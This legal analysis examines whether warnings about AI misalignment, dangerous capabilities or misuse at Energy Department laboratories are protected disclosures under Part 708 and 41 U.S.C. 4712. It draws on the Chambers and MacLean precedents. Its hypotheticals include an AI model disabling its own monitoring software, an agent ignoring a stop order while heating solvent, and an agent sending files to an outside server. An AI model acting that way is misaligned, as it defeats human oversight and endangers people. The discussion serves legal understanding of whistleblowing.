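# Whether warnings about AI misalignment or misuse are protected disclosures under Energy Department and federal contractor whistleblower law

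## The legal tests and the laboratory staff they cover

US whistleblower law forbids employers to punish staff for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to specified people or bodies. Staff can still lose their jobs for an honest warning that falls outside those limits. The limits matter at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design the country's nuclear weapons or house some of its largest supercomputers. Laboratory staff now build, use and test artificial intelligence, and they may see an AI system behave dangerously before anyone outside does.

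Suppose a laboratory employee who tests AI models finds that a model the laboratory wants to connect to its networks switches off the software that monitors it. She writes to her manager that the model is unsafe, and a month later the laboratory dismisses her. Her claim depends on whether that message was a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose content and recipient bring its author under a law against retaliation. The two most relevant laws are 10 CFR Part 708 ("Part 708"), the Energy Department's rule against retaliation by its contractors, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 ("section 4712"), a statute that protects employees of most federal contractors and grantees. No published decision under either law appears to concern such a warning, so applying their tests to AI is analysis and not settled law.

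### The laboratories and their AI work

According to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, the 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. Few of them work for the government, because the department typically owns the site and hires a company, university or nonprofit to run it and employ its staff. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the department runs itself. Its civil servants are covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act, the law for federal employees. Case law under that act has shaped the tests that contractors' staff must meet.

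Much of the laboratories' AI work serves science and the nuclear stockpile. A November 2025 executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to join the laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for training scientific models and running AI agents. Laboratory staff also help with model evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint study of how AI models might help people with hands-on biology. In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had worked with national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

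The laboratories are also customers of AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department partly lifted export controls that had led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model. National laboratories were among the roughly 100 vetted organisations that regained access first, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

The Energy Department does not lead the government's testing of commercial frontier models, the most capable systems that companies make. President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 invites developers to submit such models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Lau and colleagues, the order has the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the classified benchmarks, in consultation with the White House and other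 agencies.

A pending bill would give the department a much larger role in evaluating AI models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the department within 90 days of enactment. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part before deploying them or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would offer classified testing, including simulated attacks by expert teams.

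The bill does not assign this work to the laboratories and has no whistleblower clause. If it passed, a tester's protection would depend on whether the tester was a department civil servant or a contractor's employee. The bill is not close to passing. The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, but Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI before a recess that runs past Election Day.

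### Which employees each law reaches

Coverage under Part 708 depends on the employer's connection to a DOE site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2026) defines a contractor as a seller of goods or services with a contract or subcontract for work "directly related to activities at DOE-owned or -leased facilities". The tester in the example clearly qualifies. An engineer whom an AI company sends to install a model on a laboratory's machines might also qualify, if the company holds a contract or subcontract for the job. Her colleague at headquarters probably does not qualify if the company has only lent the government a model for review.

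Section 4712, the United States Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016), covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, as well as personal services contractors, wherever they work. A parallel statute covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

Section 4712 has a gap that matters for AI testing. It does not apply to intelligence community agencies, or to disclosures by their contractors' employees that relate to an intelligence agency's activities or concern something the employee discovered while providing services to one. The intelligence community includes the NSA and the Energy Department's own intelligence office. A laboratory tester who found a flaw while helping the NSA with its benchmarks would probably lose section 4712's protection for disclosing it. The Office of the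 Whistleblower Ombuds, an advisory office of the House of Representatives, notes in its guide that separate laws cover intelligence contractors. Part 708 has no matching exclusion, but its limit on classified information, discussed below, would matter a great deal in such a case.

### What the warning must reveal

The table compares the statute with Part 708's list. The list in the August 2026 text (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protected conduct*, 2026) is the same as it was in July.

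| Subject of the report | Part 708, at 708.5(a) | Section 4712, at 4712(a)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegality | A *substantial* violation of a law, rule or regulation | Any violation of law, rule or regulation, if related to a federal contract or grant |
| Danger | A substantial and specific danger to *employees* or to public health or safety | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
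| Mismanagement | Gross mismanagement | Gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant |
| Fraud, waste and abuse | Fraud, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority | Gross waste of federal funds; abuse of authority connected with a federal contract or grant |
| National security | Not listed | Not listed |

Part 708's illegality test requires a substantial violation, while section 4712's requires one related to a federal contract. Section 4712 is therefore easier to satisfy if the tester reports that her laboratory fed a model some records in breach of a minor contract rule. Part 708 is the better fit if she reports a serious breach of a law that has nothing to do with the laboratory's contract. At a laboratory that exists to perform one large federal contract, few breaches will be wholly unrelated to it.

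Part 708 is broader than section 4712 on danger because it expressly covers danger to employees. If an AI agent running a robotic chemistry bench endangered only three technicians, a tester relying on section 4712 would have to argue that three technicians count as the public. For people outside the laboratories, however, one feature of section 4712 may be more useful. The statute requires a link to a federal contract or grant for mismanagement, abuse of authority and illegality, but not for danger. On a plain reading, it could cover an employee of an AI company with a federal contract who reports a danger in the company's ordinary commercial product, though a tribunal might look for some link to the contract.

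Gross mismanagement means management action or inaction serious enough to threaten an agency's mission or a contract's performance. Mere error or debatable judgment does not qualify. Part 708 does not limit the term to mismanagement of a contract. This could matter if a laboratory tested a commercial model under a private agreement with its developer and managers suppressed the results.

Neither list includes national security, which complicates protection for warnings about AI because officials often describe its risks in those terms. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists national security and public safety as separate concerns. A warning that a model could help a foreign government break into a weapons laboratory's files might describe a grave threat to the country but no danger to anyone's health or safety. The person giving it would need to explain what physical harm could follow, or identify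 a security rule that the laboratory was breaking or a management failure that had left the files exposed. The next section covers tribunal rulings on how specific a danger must be.

### Reasonable belief

The tester does not have to be right, because both laws protect information that the employee "reasonably believes" shows one of the listed problems. Neither law defines the phrase, and tribunals have borrowed its meaning from the Whistleblower Protection Act. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. This test comes from the White litigation, a dispute over an Air Force education programme, and Congress wrote it into the Act in 2012.

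Under that formula, the observer only has to be one who *could* reach the conclusion, so other informed people may reach a different one. This matters for AI because experts read the same test result in opposite ways. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Lau and colleagues recount that Anthropic's chief executive refused to withdraw the company's models over what he called a "narrow potential jailbreak", and that the administration then imposed export controls, which it rescinded by the end of the month. None of these parties was disinterested. But if a laboratory employee had raised the alarm over the same jailbreak, the developer's disagreement would not by itself have made her belief unreasonable.

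The word *readily* also matters, because the observer is assumed to know the facts within the employee's easy reach, including those she did not check. Suppose a tester reports that a model switched off the monitoring software, but the activity log, which she could have opened in a minute, shows that a colleague did it by hand. Her belief that the model did it looks weak. This requirement is probably harder for a specialist to meet than for a layperson, because a specialist has access to more of the relevant evidence and knows how to read it. A warning that records the test set-up, the number of runs and the innocent explanations the employee ruled out will be much easier to defend than a bare statement that the model is unsafe.

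### Who must receive it

Part 708 protects disclosures to five kinds of recipient:

- an Energy Department official whose duties include programme management, or investigating or enforcing rules on government contractors or on the subject matter of a contract;
- a member of Congress;
- any other government official responsible for overseeing operations at a department site;
- the employer;
- a higher-tier contractor.

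Section 4712 has seven:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general, the official who investigates waste and wrongdoing within an agency;
- the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract or grant at the relevant agency;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
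- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the contractor, subcontractor or grantee whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

The tester's message to her manager satisfies Part 708, because telling the employer is enough under that rule. Under section 4712 she would also have to show that this manager was responsible for dealing with misconduct, and the leader of a research team may not have that responsibility. Copying the message to the laboratory's ethics or compliance office would remove most of the doubt.

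Neither list includes journalists, whom many such laws also omit, or outside safety researchers. More surprisingly, neither includes the company that made the model. A tester who finds a flaw in a commercial system may think first of telling its developer, which is best placed to fix it, but the developer is ordinarily neither her employer nor a contractor above her employer. It is also doubtful that CISA qualifies. It helps lead the federal review of frontier models, but it does not oversee operations at Energy Department sites or manage the laboratories' contracts, and it is not primarily a law enforcement agency. She may therefore lack protection from retaliation if she warns the officials with the most reason to want the information.

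Congress is on both lists, though that route has become more complicated for contractors. An executive order of November 20, 2026 requires them to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately of congressional requests about their dealings with the executive branch. The order leaves employees' rights intact, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). However, section 4712 has a narrow exception for a reprisal that an executive branch official has validly ordered through a mandatory directive, and no court has decided whether an instruction under the new order could qualify.

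An employee can lose protection even when she makes a disclosure to a permitted recipient. Part 708 bars a complaint if the employee improperly revealed classified or sensitive information in making the disclosure, in violation of an executive order, statute or regulation, and it expressly leaves the rules on such information in force. Section 4712 likewise creates no new right to disclose classified information. This problem arises routinely in AI testing at a weapons laboratory. If a model gives a tester a usable detail of weapon design, the transcript she needs as evidence may contain Restricted Data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. She can report it to a cleared official over an approved system, but if she emails the transcript to a congressional office that lacks clearance, she may forfeit her Part 708 complaint even though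 a member of Congress is a permitted recipient.

Rights under section 4712 survive any "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment", which would include an ordinary confidentiality agreement that a laboratory required of its testers at a model developer's request.

### Choosing a route, and how long each may last

Under Part 708, the tester has 90 days after learning of the retaliation to file a complaint with the department, whose Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates and decides it. Under section 4712, she has three years to complain to the inspector general. If the head of the agency denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days, she can generally sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

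The burdens of proof are much the same under both routes. She must show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The contractor must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She generally cannot pursue both routes on the same facts, but she can still use Part 708 if the inspector general makes an initial inquiry and decides not to investigate further.

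That choice can depend on who the contractor is. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds cautions that courts have limited enforcement of section 4712 against state bodies, which have sovereign immunity from many lawsuits. The University of California is a state body, and in a 1997 case about a job at Lawrence Livermore, the Supreme Court held that it kept its immunity even though the Energy Department had agreed to cover its losses. A tester at Lawrence Berkeley, which the university runs, may therefore be unable to get a jury trial under section 4712, which makes the 90-day deadline under Part 708 more important to her than to a tester at Sandia.

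Part 708 is also the less secure of the two laws, because the department can repeal its own rule. *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which the Department of Energy issued in May 2026, would have made Part 708 expire on July 13, 2027 unless the Secretary extended it. Rules on classified information and on the reliability of nuclear workers would have had five years before expiring. The department withdrew the measure on July 9 after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending then, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the department adopts that proposal and then lets Part 708 lapse, laboratory staff would lose the express protection for reporting dangers to employees and the broader wording on mismanagement. Section 4712 would remain, since only Congress can repeal it.

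Congress has been moving to strengthen section 4712. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would protect employees who refuse unlawful orders and remove the exception for mandatory directives. It does not mention AI or national security, and it leaves the danger test unchanged. Both chambers passed versions, but FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported that the two chambers still had to reconcile them. The National Law Review was still describing the existing law in late November.

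### Three kinds of AI concern

People use "unsafe" for several different problems with AI, and the legal tests treat them differently.

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The model that switches off its own monitoring is an example. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers misalignment with two terms, "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario". Scheming behavior means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Loss of control is defined very broadly and includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in one paragraph would meet that definition. Nobody would call that a substantial and specific danger, so a misalignment report needs to explain what the model controls and whom its behaviour could hurt.

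A *dangerous capability* is a model's ability to carry out, or seriously help with, acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development. For example, a model might give a tester posing as a novice a workable method for growing a lethal pathogen. The model may be doing exactly what the user asked. No harm has occurred yet, and any future harm depends on a choice by someone the tester cannot identify.

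*Misuse* is the use of an AI system by people for unlawful or harmful ends, as when a manager has a model search employees' private medical records to decide whom to lay off. An employee who reports this can rely on the illegality test even if the model worked perfectly, because the report concerns the manager's conduct. The employee need not show any danger to health or safety. Reports of misalignment and dangerous capability will more often have to rely on the danger test, where the difficulty is usually showing how likely the harm is and how soon it might come.

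## Two decided cases on how specific a danger must be

The danger test in section 4712 uses the same words as the Whistleblower Protection Act, and most case law on that wording comes from civil servants' disputes. These go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and then usually to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

Two cases matter most here. Teresa Chambers, a police chief, told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was taking marshals off flights during a hijacking alert. MacLean's case reached the Supreme Court, but the Court never ruled on whether he had revealed a danger. Chambers's case is therefore the better guide to how specific a warning must be.

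### A police chief's complaint about staffing

In February 2002, Chambers took charge of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In a statement on the House Oversight Committee's website (2012), she recalled being an outsider and the force's first woman chief, with a mission to modernise it after the September 11 attacks.

By late 2003 the force was moving officers from ordinary patrols to guard major monuments, and the White House budget office had decided not to seek more money for it. On November 20 Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter that the shortage was making parks and parkways less safe. On December 2, the day the article appeared, she said much the same thing in an e-mail to a staff member of the House subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's funding.

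That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, barred her from giving interviews without clearance. He put her on leave three days later, and on December 17 he proposed to dismiss her on six charges of misconduct. One charge concerned her public remarks about security, and another concerned her disclosure of a budget request. Two concerned earlier incidents, such as failing to carry out a supervisor's instructions, and the department had not disciplined her for those incidents before she spoke out. The department dismissed her in July 2004.

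The Board upheld the dismissal in 2006. The majority treated Chambers's warning as a policy disagreement, which it considered protected only if the legitimacy of the policy was "not debatable among reasonable people". Reasonable people can debate the right size of a police budget, so her warning was not protected.

### The three danger factors

Chambers appealed, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), Judge Sharon Prost of the Federal Circuit held that the Board had applied the wrong test. The "not debatable" standard comes from the White litigation and applies to gross mismanagement. Congress listed danger separately, so an employee who reveals a danger does not also have to prove that the policy behind it was indefensible. By the same reasoning, an employee may be able to report a danger that results from connecting a model to a laboratory's network, even though the laboratory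 may have respectable grounds for connecting it.

Prost then set out three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough:

- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify;
- when the harm may occur, with the immediate or near future counting for much more than the distant future;
- the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences.

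Likelihood and timing determine how specific a danger is, while the nature of the harm determines how substantial it is. The statute requires the danger to be both substantial and specific, so a terrible outcome does not make up for a vague account of how it would happen. The court set no minimum probability and no limit on how far off the harm could be, leaving open how a tribunal should treat a small but well-evidenced chance of mass death, the kind of risk some AI researchers worry about most.

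The harm does not need to have happened already. The court quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains in general terms that the agency is not doing enough for the environment is not protected. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, even if the reactor has not overheated. Yet the same opinion cites *Herman v. Department of Justice*, a 1999 case, for the rule that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify. Read literally, that rule would exclude the engineer too. The facts of *Herman*, described below, support a narrower reading.

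Judge Mayer dissented in part. He agreed that the Board had confused two tests but saw no point in sending the case back, because Chambers's fears concerned "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors" and were plainly not specific.

### How each of her statements fared

The two members of the Merit Systems Protection Board then split in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2009). Chairman Neil McPhie found several of the statements protected, and Vice Chairman Mary Rose found none protected. Both upheld the dismissal, McPhie because he thought the department would have dismissed Chambers anyway.

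Chambers appealed again. Judge Dyk, writing for the Federal Circuit in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), focused on one statement about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway. Chambers had said that accidents there were rising and that patrols were often down to two officers, half the recommended number. Dyk found the statement protected because more traffic accidents are a serious danger to the public, the harm had already occurred, and Chambers had identified its cause.

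The court also found Chambers's belief reasonable. Murphy had acknowledged that a change in patrol staffing could affect traffic safety, and Chambers had expertise in the subject. Specialist knowledge can therefore support a whistleblower's claim as well as weaken it.

The court refused to protect Chambers's remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. She argued that it was part of a larger disclosure that too little money meant too few officers, which created danger. The court answered that the figure itself revealed no danger. For the same reason, a court would probably not protect an AI tester who discloses only that her laboratory has cut the budget for model evaluation.

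The court left most of the other statements to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The table combines the court's findings with those in the Board's decision in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011).

| What Chambers said | To whom | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are up on a parkway with two officers instead of four | Reporter | Yes | The harm had occurred and she named its cause |
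| Drug dealers are returning to smaller parks | Reporter | Yes | The harm had occurred and she linked it to fewer patrols |
| There are not enough officers to protect the parks | Reporter | Yes | Her more detailed statements supported it |
| Officers are working 12-hour shifts with few breaks | Reporter | No | She gave no example of fatigue causing harm |
| She fears that a visitor or employee will be harmed or killed | Reporter | No | Too vague, with no supporting facts |
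| She has asked for $8 million more | Reporter | No | The figure revealed no danger |
| Officers on another parkway are ignoring drunk drivers because an arrest would take two of them off the road | House staff member | Yes | A specific danger already existed |
| The shortage will "almost surely" cost lives or destroy a monument | House staff member | No | Too speculative |

Chambers's most alarming statements were the least successful. The Board accepted that staffing might fall so low that someone could reasonably predict deaths, but she had given no facts to show that the force had reached that point. Her general complaint about protecting the parks succeeded because she gave details with it. For a tester, this suggests that the sentence "this model is unsafe" can be part of a protected disclosure if the same message describes what the model did, what it controls and who could get hurt.

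The drunk-driving statement is the closest of these to a warning about AI. Chambers did not identify a crash caused by letting drunk drivers go. The Board treated the lack of enforcement as a danger that already existed, because anyone can see how it leads to injury. A tester could make a similar argument about a model that has already disabled a safety control, if it is about as easy to see how that could lead to injury.

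The department could still try to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed Chambers on the remaining charges. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that the department would have taken no action against her without her disclosures. JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reported that the Board gave the government 20 days to reinstate her and ordered back pay with interest. She returned to her post that month, about seven years after losing it, according to Federal News Network's *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011).

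Chambers won, but her case shows how unpredictable the test is. The administrative judge who first heard it, the Board's majority in 2006, Rose and Mayer all thought she had revealed no danger specific enough to qualify. Even those who sided with her differed on which dangers did. McPhie counted the return of homeless people to the parks as a danger to public safety, while the 2011 Board relied only on the drug dealing.

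The 2011 decision also addressed an objection based on *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*, a 2001 Federal Circuit ruling that denied protection to disclosures employees made through normal channels as part of their normal duties. The Board found that appealing to a House staff member for more money was not one of Chambers's normal duties. Congress softened the *Huffman* rule for civil servants in 2012. Without that change, a civil servant who tested AI models for a living could have lost protection for the reports her job required.

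### Warnings that were too general or remote

McPhie's 2009 opinion also reviewed earlier cases in which employees had failed the danger test:

- In *Herman*, a psychologist complained that a prison had no suicide watch room. An informal agreement gave the prison the use of one at a hospital next door, and he alleged only that the room might be unavailable if somebody "dropped the ball".
- In *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), an employee objected to a planned reorganisation on health and safety grounds without naming a single hazard. The Board remarked that his claims did not "even rise to the level of vagueness".
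- In *Smart v. Department of the Army* (2005), a security guard complained of inadequate training but described neither any harm that it had caused nor facts that made harm likely.
- In *Mogyorossy v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), a guard objected that he could load only three shells into a gun that held four. He gave no example of a danger that had resulted or was likely to.
- In *Prescott v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1981), an employee complained that a research institute had dropped child abuse from its mission, but offered no evidence of what would follow.

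*Herman* looks less harsh on its facts than in the Federal Circuit's one-line summary. The psychologist's complaint was weak because a safeguard existed and he had no evidence that it was failing, not because any suicide would have been in the future. A failure of a reactor's cooling system would be in the future too. An AI tester could easily make the same mistake as the psychologist. If a model switches off its monitoring software but a second system records everything and can cut the model's access, the danger depends on the second system also failing, and the tester would need to explain why it might.

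The employees who succeeded had given much more detail. The closest comparison with the guard in *Smart* is *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, a 2008 case about an agency that transports nuclear weapons. Johnston objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience. He explained that training exercises took place in extreme weather with live ammunition and had already caused serious injury. Both men complained about poor preparation for dangerous work, but Johnston showed how somebody would get hurt.

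In two other successful cases, the employees had already been harmed. One was coughing up blood because of a faulty sandblasting hood, and the other had sinus infections that he blamed on missile residue.

*Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992) is more helpful to people who warn about AI, because the danger came from the acts of strangers. Braga, a designer of body armour, reported that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat the Army had told him to design against. He could not have said who would lay a mine or which soldier would step on it. The Board still protected his warning because he could compare a known threat with a known level of protection. Mayer contrasted this with Chambers's fears about criminals she could not identify. A tester who warns that a model could help an attacker will want evidence like Braga's.

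*Johnston* calls for caution as a precedent because it was decided at a preliminary stage, where an employee needs only plausible allegations to get a hearing. At trial, she must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her disclosure was protected. McPhie thought the detail of the facts had determined the outcome at both stages.

### An air marshal and the cancelled missions

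MacLean joined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as an air marshal in 2001. In late July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security warned that al Qaeda was planning suicide hijackings, and that at least one attack could come by the end of the summer. The TSA briefed all its marshals. A few days later it sent MacLean, who worked from Las Vegas, a text message cancelling every overnight mission from the city until early August.

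According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), MacLean asked a supervisor why marshals had been taken off the flights and was told that the TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the department's inspector general, whose office told him that nothing could be done, so he told an MSNBC reporter. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the TSA put marshals back on the flights within 24 hours of the story.

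The TSA discovered that he was the source only after he appeared on television in 2004. It fired him in April 2006 on a charge of disclosing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information that TSA regulations protect.

The litigation turned on secrecy. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee generally cannot claim protection for a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law". The tribunals took several different views of whether that phrase covered MacLean's:

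- In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the text message was sensitive security information, although the TSA had not labelled it as such when sending it.
- In 2009 the Board held that the TSA's regulation counted as "law".
- In 2011 the Board abandoned that view, but held that the statute behind the regulation prohibited the disclosure.
- In 2013 the Federal Circuit disagreed, because the statute only told officials to write regulations.
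- In 2015 the Supreme Court affirmed the Federal Circuit's decision by seven votes to two.

Chief Justice John Roberts gave three main reasons for excluding regulations. Congress had repeatedly written "law, rule, or regulation" in the same part of the Act, once in the sentence at issue, so its choice of "law" alone looked deliberate. The neighbouring exception, for national defence and foreign affairs secrets, requires an order from the president, so it would be odd if any agency could create an exception by regulation. And if regulations counted, an agency could defeat the Act by writing one that banned whistleblowing. According to SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute*, the opinion largely followed MacLean's brief.

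The government warned that this reading would leave the secrecy of security information to the judgment of 60,000 TSA employees. The Supreme Court called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the president to address.

None of these rulings decided whether MacLean had revealed a substantial and specific danger. The Board had not needed to decide this. The 2013 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security*, sent the case back to determine whether his disclosure qualified for protection. Judge Wallach, concurring in the Federal Circuit's *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), wrote that the alleged facts, if proven, were "at the core of the Whistleblower Protection Act". This is encouraging for whistleblowers, but it is one judge's remark about unproven facts. No precedential ruling on the danger question appears to have followed.

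MacLean's warning would probably have done well on the three factors. An attack might have come within weeks and could have killed many people. Likelihood is the weakest of the three, since the government's advisory named the East Coast among the targets but not Las Vegas. Still, he was relying on an official threat assessment and on a statute that made long nonstop flights a priority for marshals. He also believed the cancellations broke that statute, so he could have used the illegality test as well.

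The government argued that MacLean's disclosure was itself dangerous, because even the possibility of a marshal on board deters hijackers and he had publicly revealed which flights had none. On the penalty, the Federal Circuit accepted that the Board could reasonably give this risk more weight than his good intentions. An employee who published a working method for defeating a model's safeguards could expect a similar argument.

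MacLean's victory helps laboratory contractors' employees less than it helps civil servants. He and Chambers both went to reporters, whom neither Part 708 nor section 4712 lists as recipients. MacLean's complaint to his supervisor would have satisfied Part 708, and his call to the inspector general would have satisfied section 4712, but the disclosure he was fired for would have satisfied neither. Part 708's bar on improper disclosures also covers those that breach a *regulation*, the kind of prohibition the Supreme Court found insufficient to remove his protection. The Ninth Circuit's ruling suggests that the lack of a label on a document may be no defence.

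The Federal Circuit cited the Trade Secrets Act as an example of a statute specific enough to remove whistleblower protection. The Act penalises federal employees for revealing companies' confidential information. Even a civil servant testing a commercial model might therefore lose her case if she sent a reporter the developer's confidential test data, however serious the danger.

### Disagreement with a lawful policy

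Chambers and MacLean both objected to decisions about how to spend limited money. Congress did not want every complaint about such routine decisions to become a whistleblower case. When it amended the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2012, it excluded communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise an agency's discretion. These communications are still protected if the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in the Act.

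The exclusion mainly confirms that dissent alone is not enough. Even before the amendment, an employee had to reveal one of those things for a disclosure to be protected, and the Federal Circuit had held in 2008 that a disclosure about a danger does not lose protection because a policy caused the danger. Midpage's *Standley v. MSPB*, a summary of a later Federal Circuit case, lists much the same rule on policy disputes and still cites *Chambers* for the danger factors. No later decision appears to have replaced those factors.

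Neither Part 708 nor section 4712 appears to contain an equivalent exclusion. A tribunal could still reach a similar result under either provision by holding that a complaint about policy reveals none of the problems it lists.

Suppose a laboratory lawfully decides to let an AI agent run its chemistry equipment overnight without a human operator. A technician who writes that the technology is too immature and management is moving too fast is disagreeing with a policy. Even if she is right, she probably has no protection under the danger test. Her position would be much stronger if she wrote that during last week's trial the agent twice kept heating a flammable solvent after the operator told it to stop, and that starting Monday nobody will be there to cut the power while the night cleaners are in the building.

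## Warnings and dissent at Sandia and Los Alamos

Two people dismissed from the nuclear weapons laboratories were in a position closer to an AI tester's than Chambers and MacLean, who were civil servants. Shawn Carpenter, a network analyst at Sandia, won millions of dollars from a jury without using Part 708. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, lost his first Part 708 complaint and was later dismissed.

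### An analyst who went to the FBI

Carpenter protected Sandia's computer networks from hackers while a Lockheed Martin company ran the laboratory. In 2002 he started detecting attacks, and he traced some intruders by hacking into the machines they were using. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Verdicts* (2007), he found stolen military documents and, by his own account, asked his supervisors for permission to send them to federal officials. They refused, and he took the information to the FBI anyway.

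Sandia fired Carpenter in January 2005 for insubordination and for using its information outside the laboratory. FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) reports his account of the insubordination, which was that he had refused an order not to tell anyone, inside or outside Sandia, about serious breaches of national security. Sandia also alleged that his backhacking broke the law. In an interview quoted in Schneier's *Interview with Sandia Whistleblower*, Carpenter replied that he had regularly used similar techniques to recover stolen Sandia password files.

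He sued for wrongful discharge in New Mexico state court. On February 13, 2007, the jury awarded him about $4.7 million, including $4.3 million in punitive damages and $350,000 for psychological stress. Sandia said it was considering an appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether his report would have been a protected disclosure under federal law. Congress did not enact section 4712 until 2013. Part 708 already existed, but under its current text, an employee who has pursued a state-law remedy usually cannot file a Part 708 complaint on the same facts.

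If he had chosen Part 708, his weakest argument would have been that his disclosure met the danger test, because the theft of military documents threatens national security but not obviously anyone's health or safety.

Carpenter seems to have a better argument under the illegality test, because breaking into a computer is a crime and Part 708 does not specify whose violation of law an employee must reveal. A tribunal might still decide that a rule about wrongdoing at Energy Department sites does not cover crimes by foreign hackers. He would have had a stronger case if he had reported Sandia's own conduct and a security rule required the laboratory to pass on what he had found.

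Gross mismanagement may have been his best argument. If managers at a weapons laboratory ordered an analyst to keep quiet about continuing thefts of military secrets, a reasonable person could think the managers were endangering the laboratory's mission. Sandia could answer that it had good reason to stop an employee from breaking into other people's computers, which could be true even if the order to keep quiet was gross mismanagement.

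Another problem is that the FBI does not appear to qualify as a recipient under Part 708, though his request to his supervisors would count. Section 4712 would suit him better today because it lists law enforcement agencies as recipients.

The backhacking itself could have disqualified a Part 708 complaint, because the rule excludes complaints involving misconduct that the employee deliberately caused without the employer's direction. An AI tester could face the same problem if she noticed that an AI agent on the laboratory's network had been sending files to an outside server and broke into that server to see what the agent had sent. Even if her warning were correct and important, the laboratory would have a plausible reason, unrelated to the warning, to fire her.

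### A political scientist who argued for disarmament

Doyle had worked at Los Alamos since 1997. In February 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article challenging the principles of nuclear deterrence. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) described the article as supporting President Obama's call to move towards a world without nuclear weapons.

The laboratory's classification office had cleared the article for release on January 29. On the day it appeared, February 6, the chief classification officer decided that part of it was classified. Doyle said that at a meeting the next day, four people trained to make such judgments, including him, all thought it was unclassified. Officials at the Energy and State departments agreed with the chief classification officer.

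Doyle filed a Part 708 complaint in November 2013, while he still had his job. He alleged that the laboratory had cancelled his work travel, put him on unpaid leave for a day, suspended one security clearance for 30 days and revoked another. The department's whistleblower programme manager dismissed the complaint, and he appealed to the Office of Hearings and Appeals.

In *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), a Department of Energy office ruled against Doyle, who had claimed to be reporting a misuse of classification rules. The office's director, Poli Marmolejos, considered the claim a disagreement with an official whose job was to make classification decisions. He found that a "debatable assertion" that the official had misapplied guidance did not reveal a substantial violation of law.

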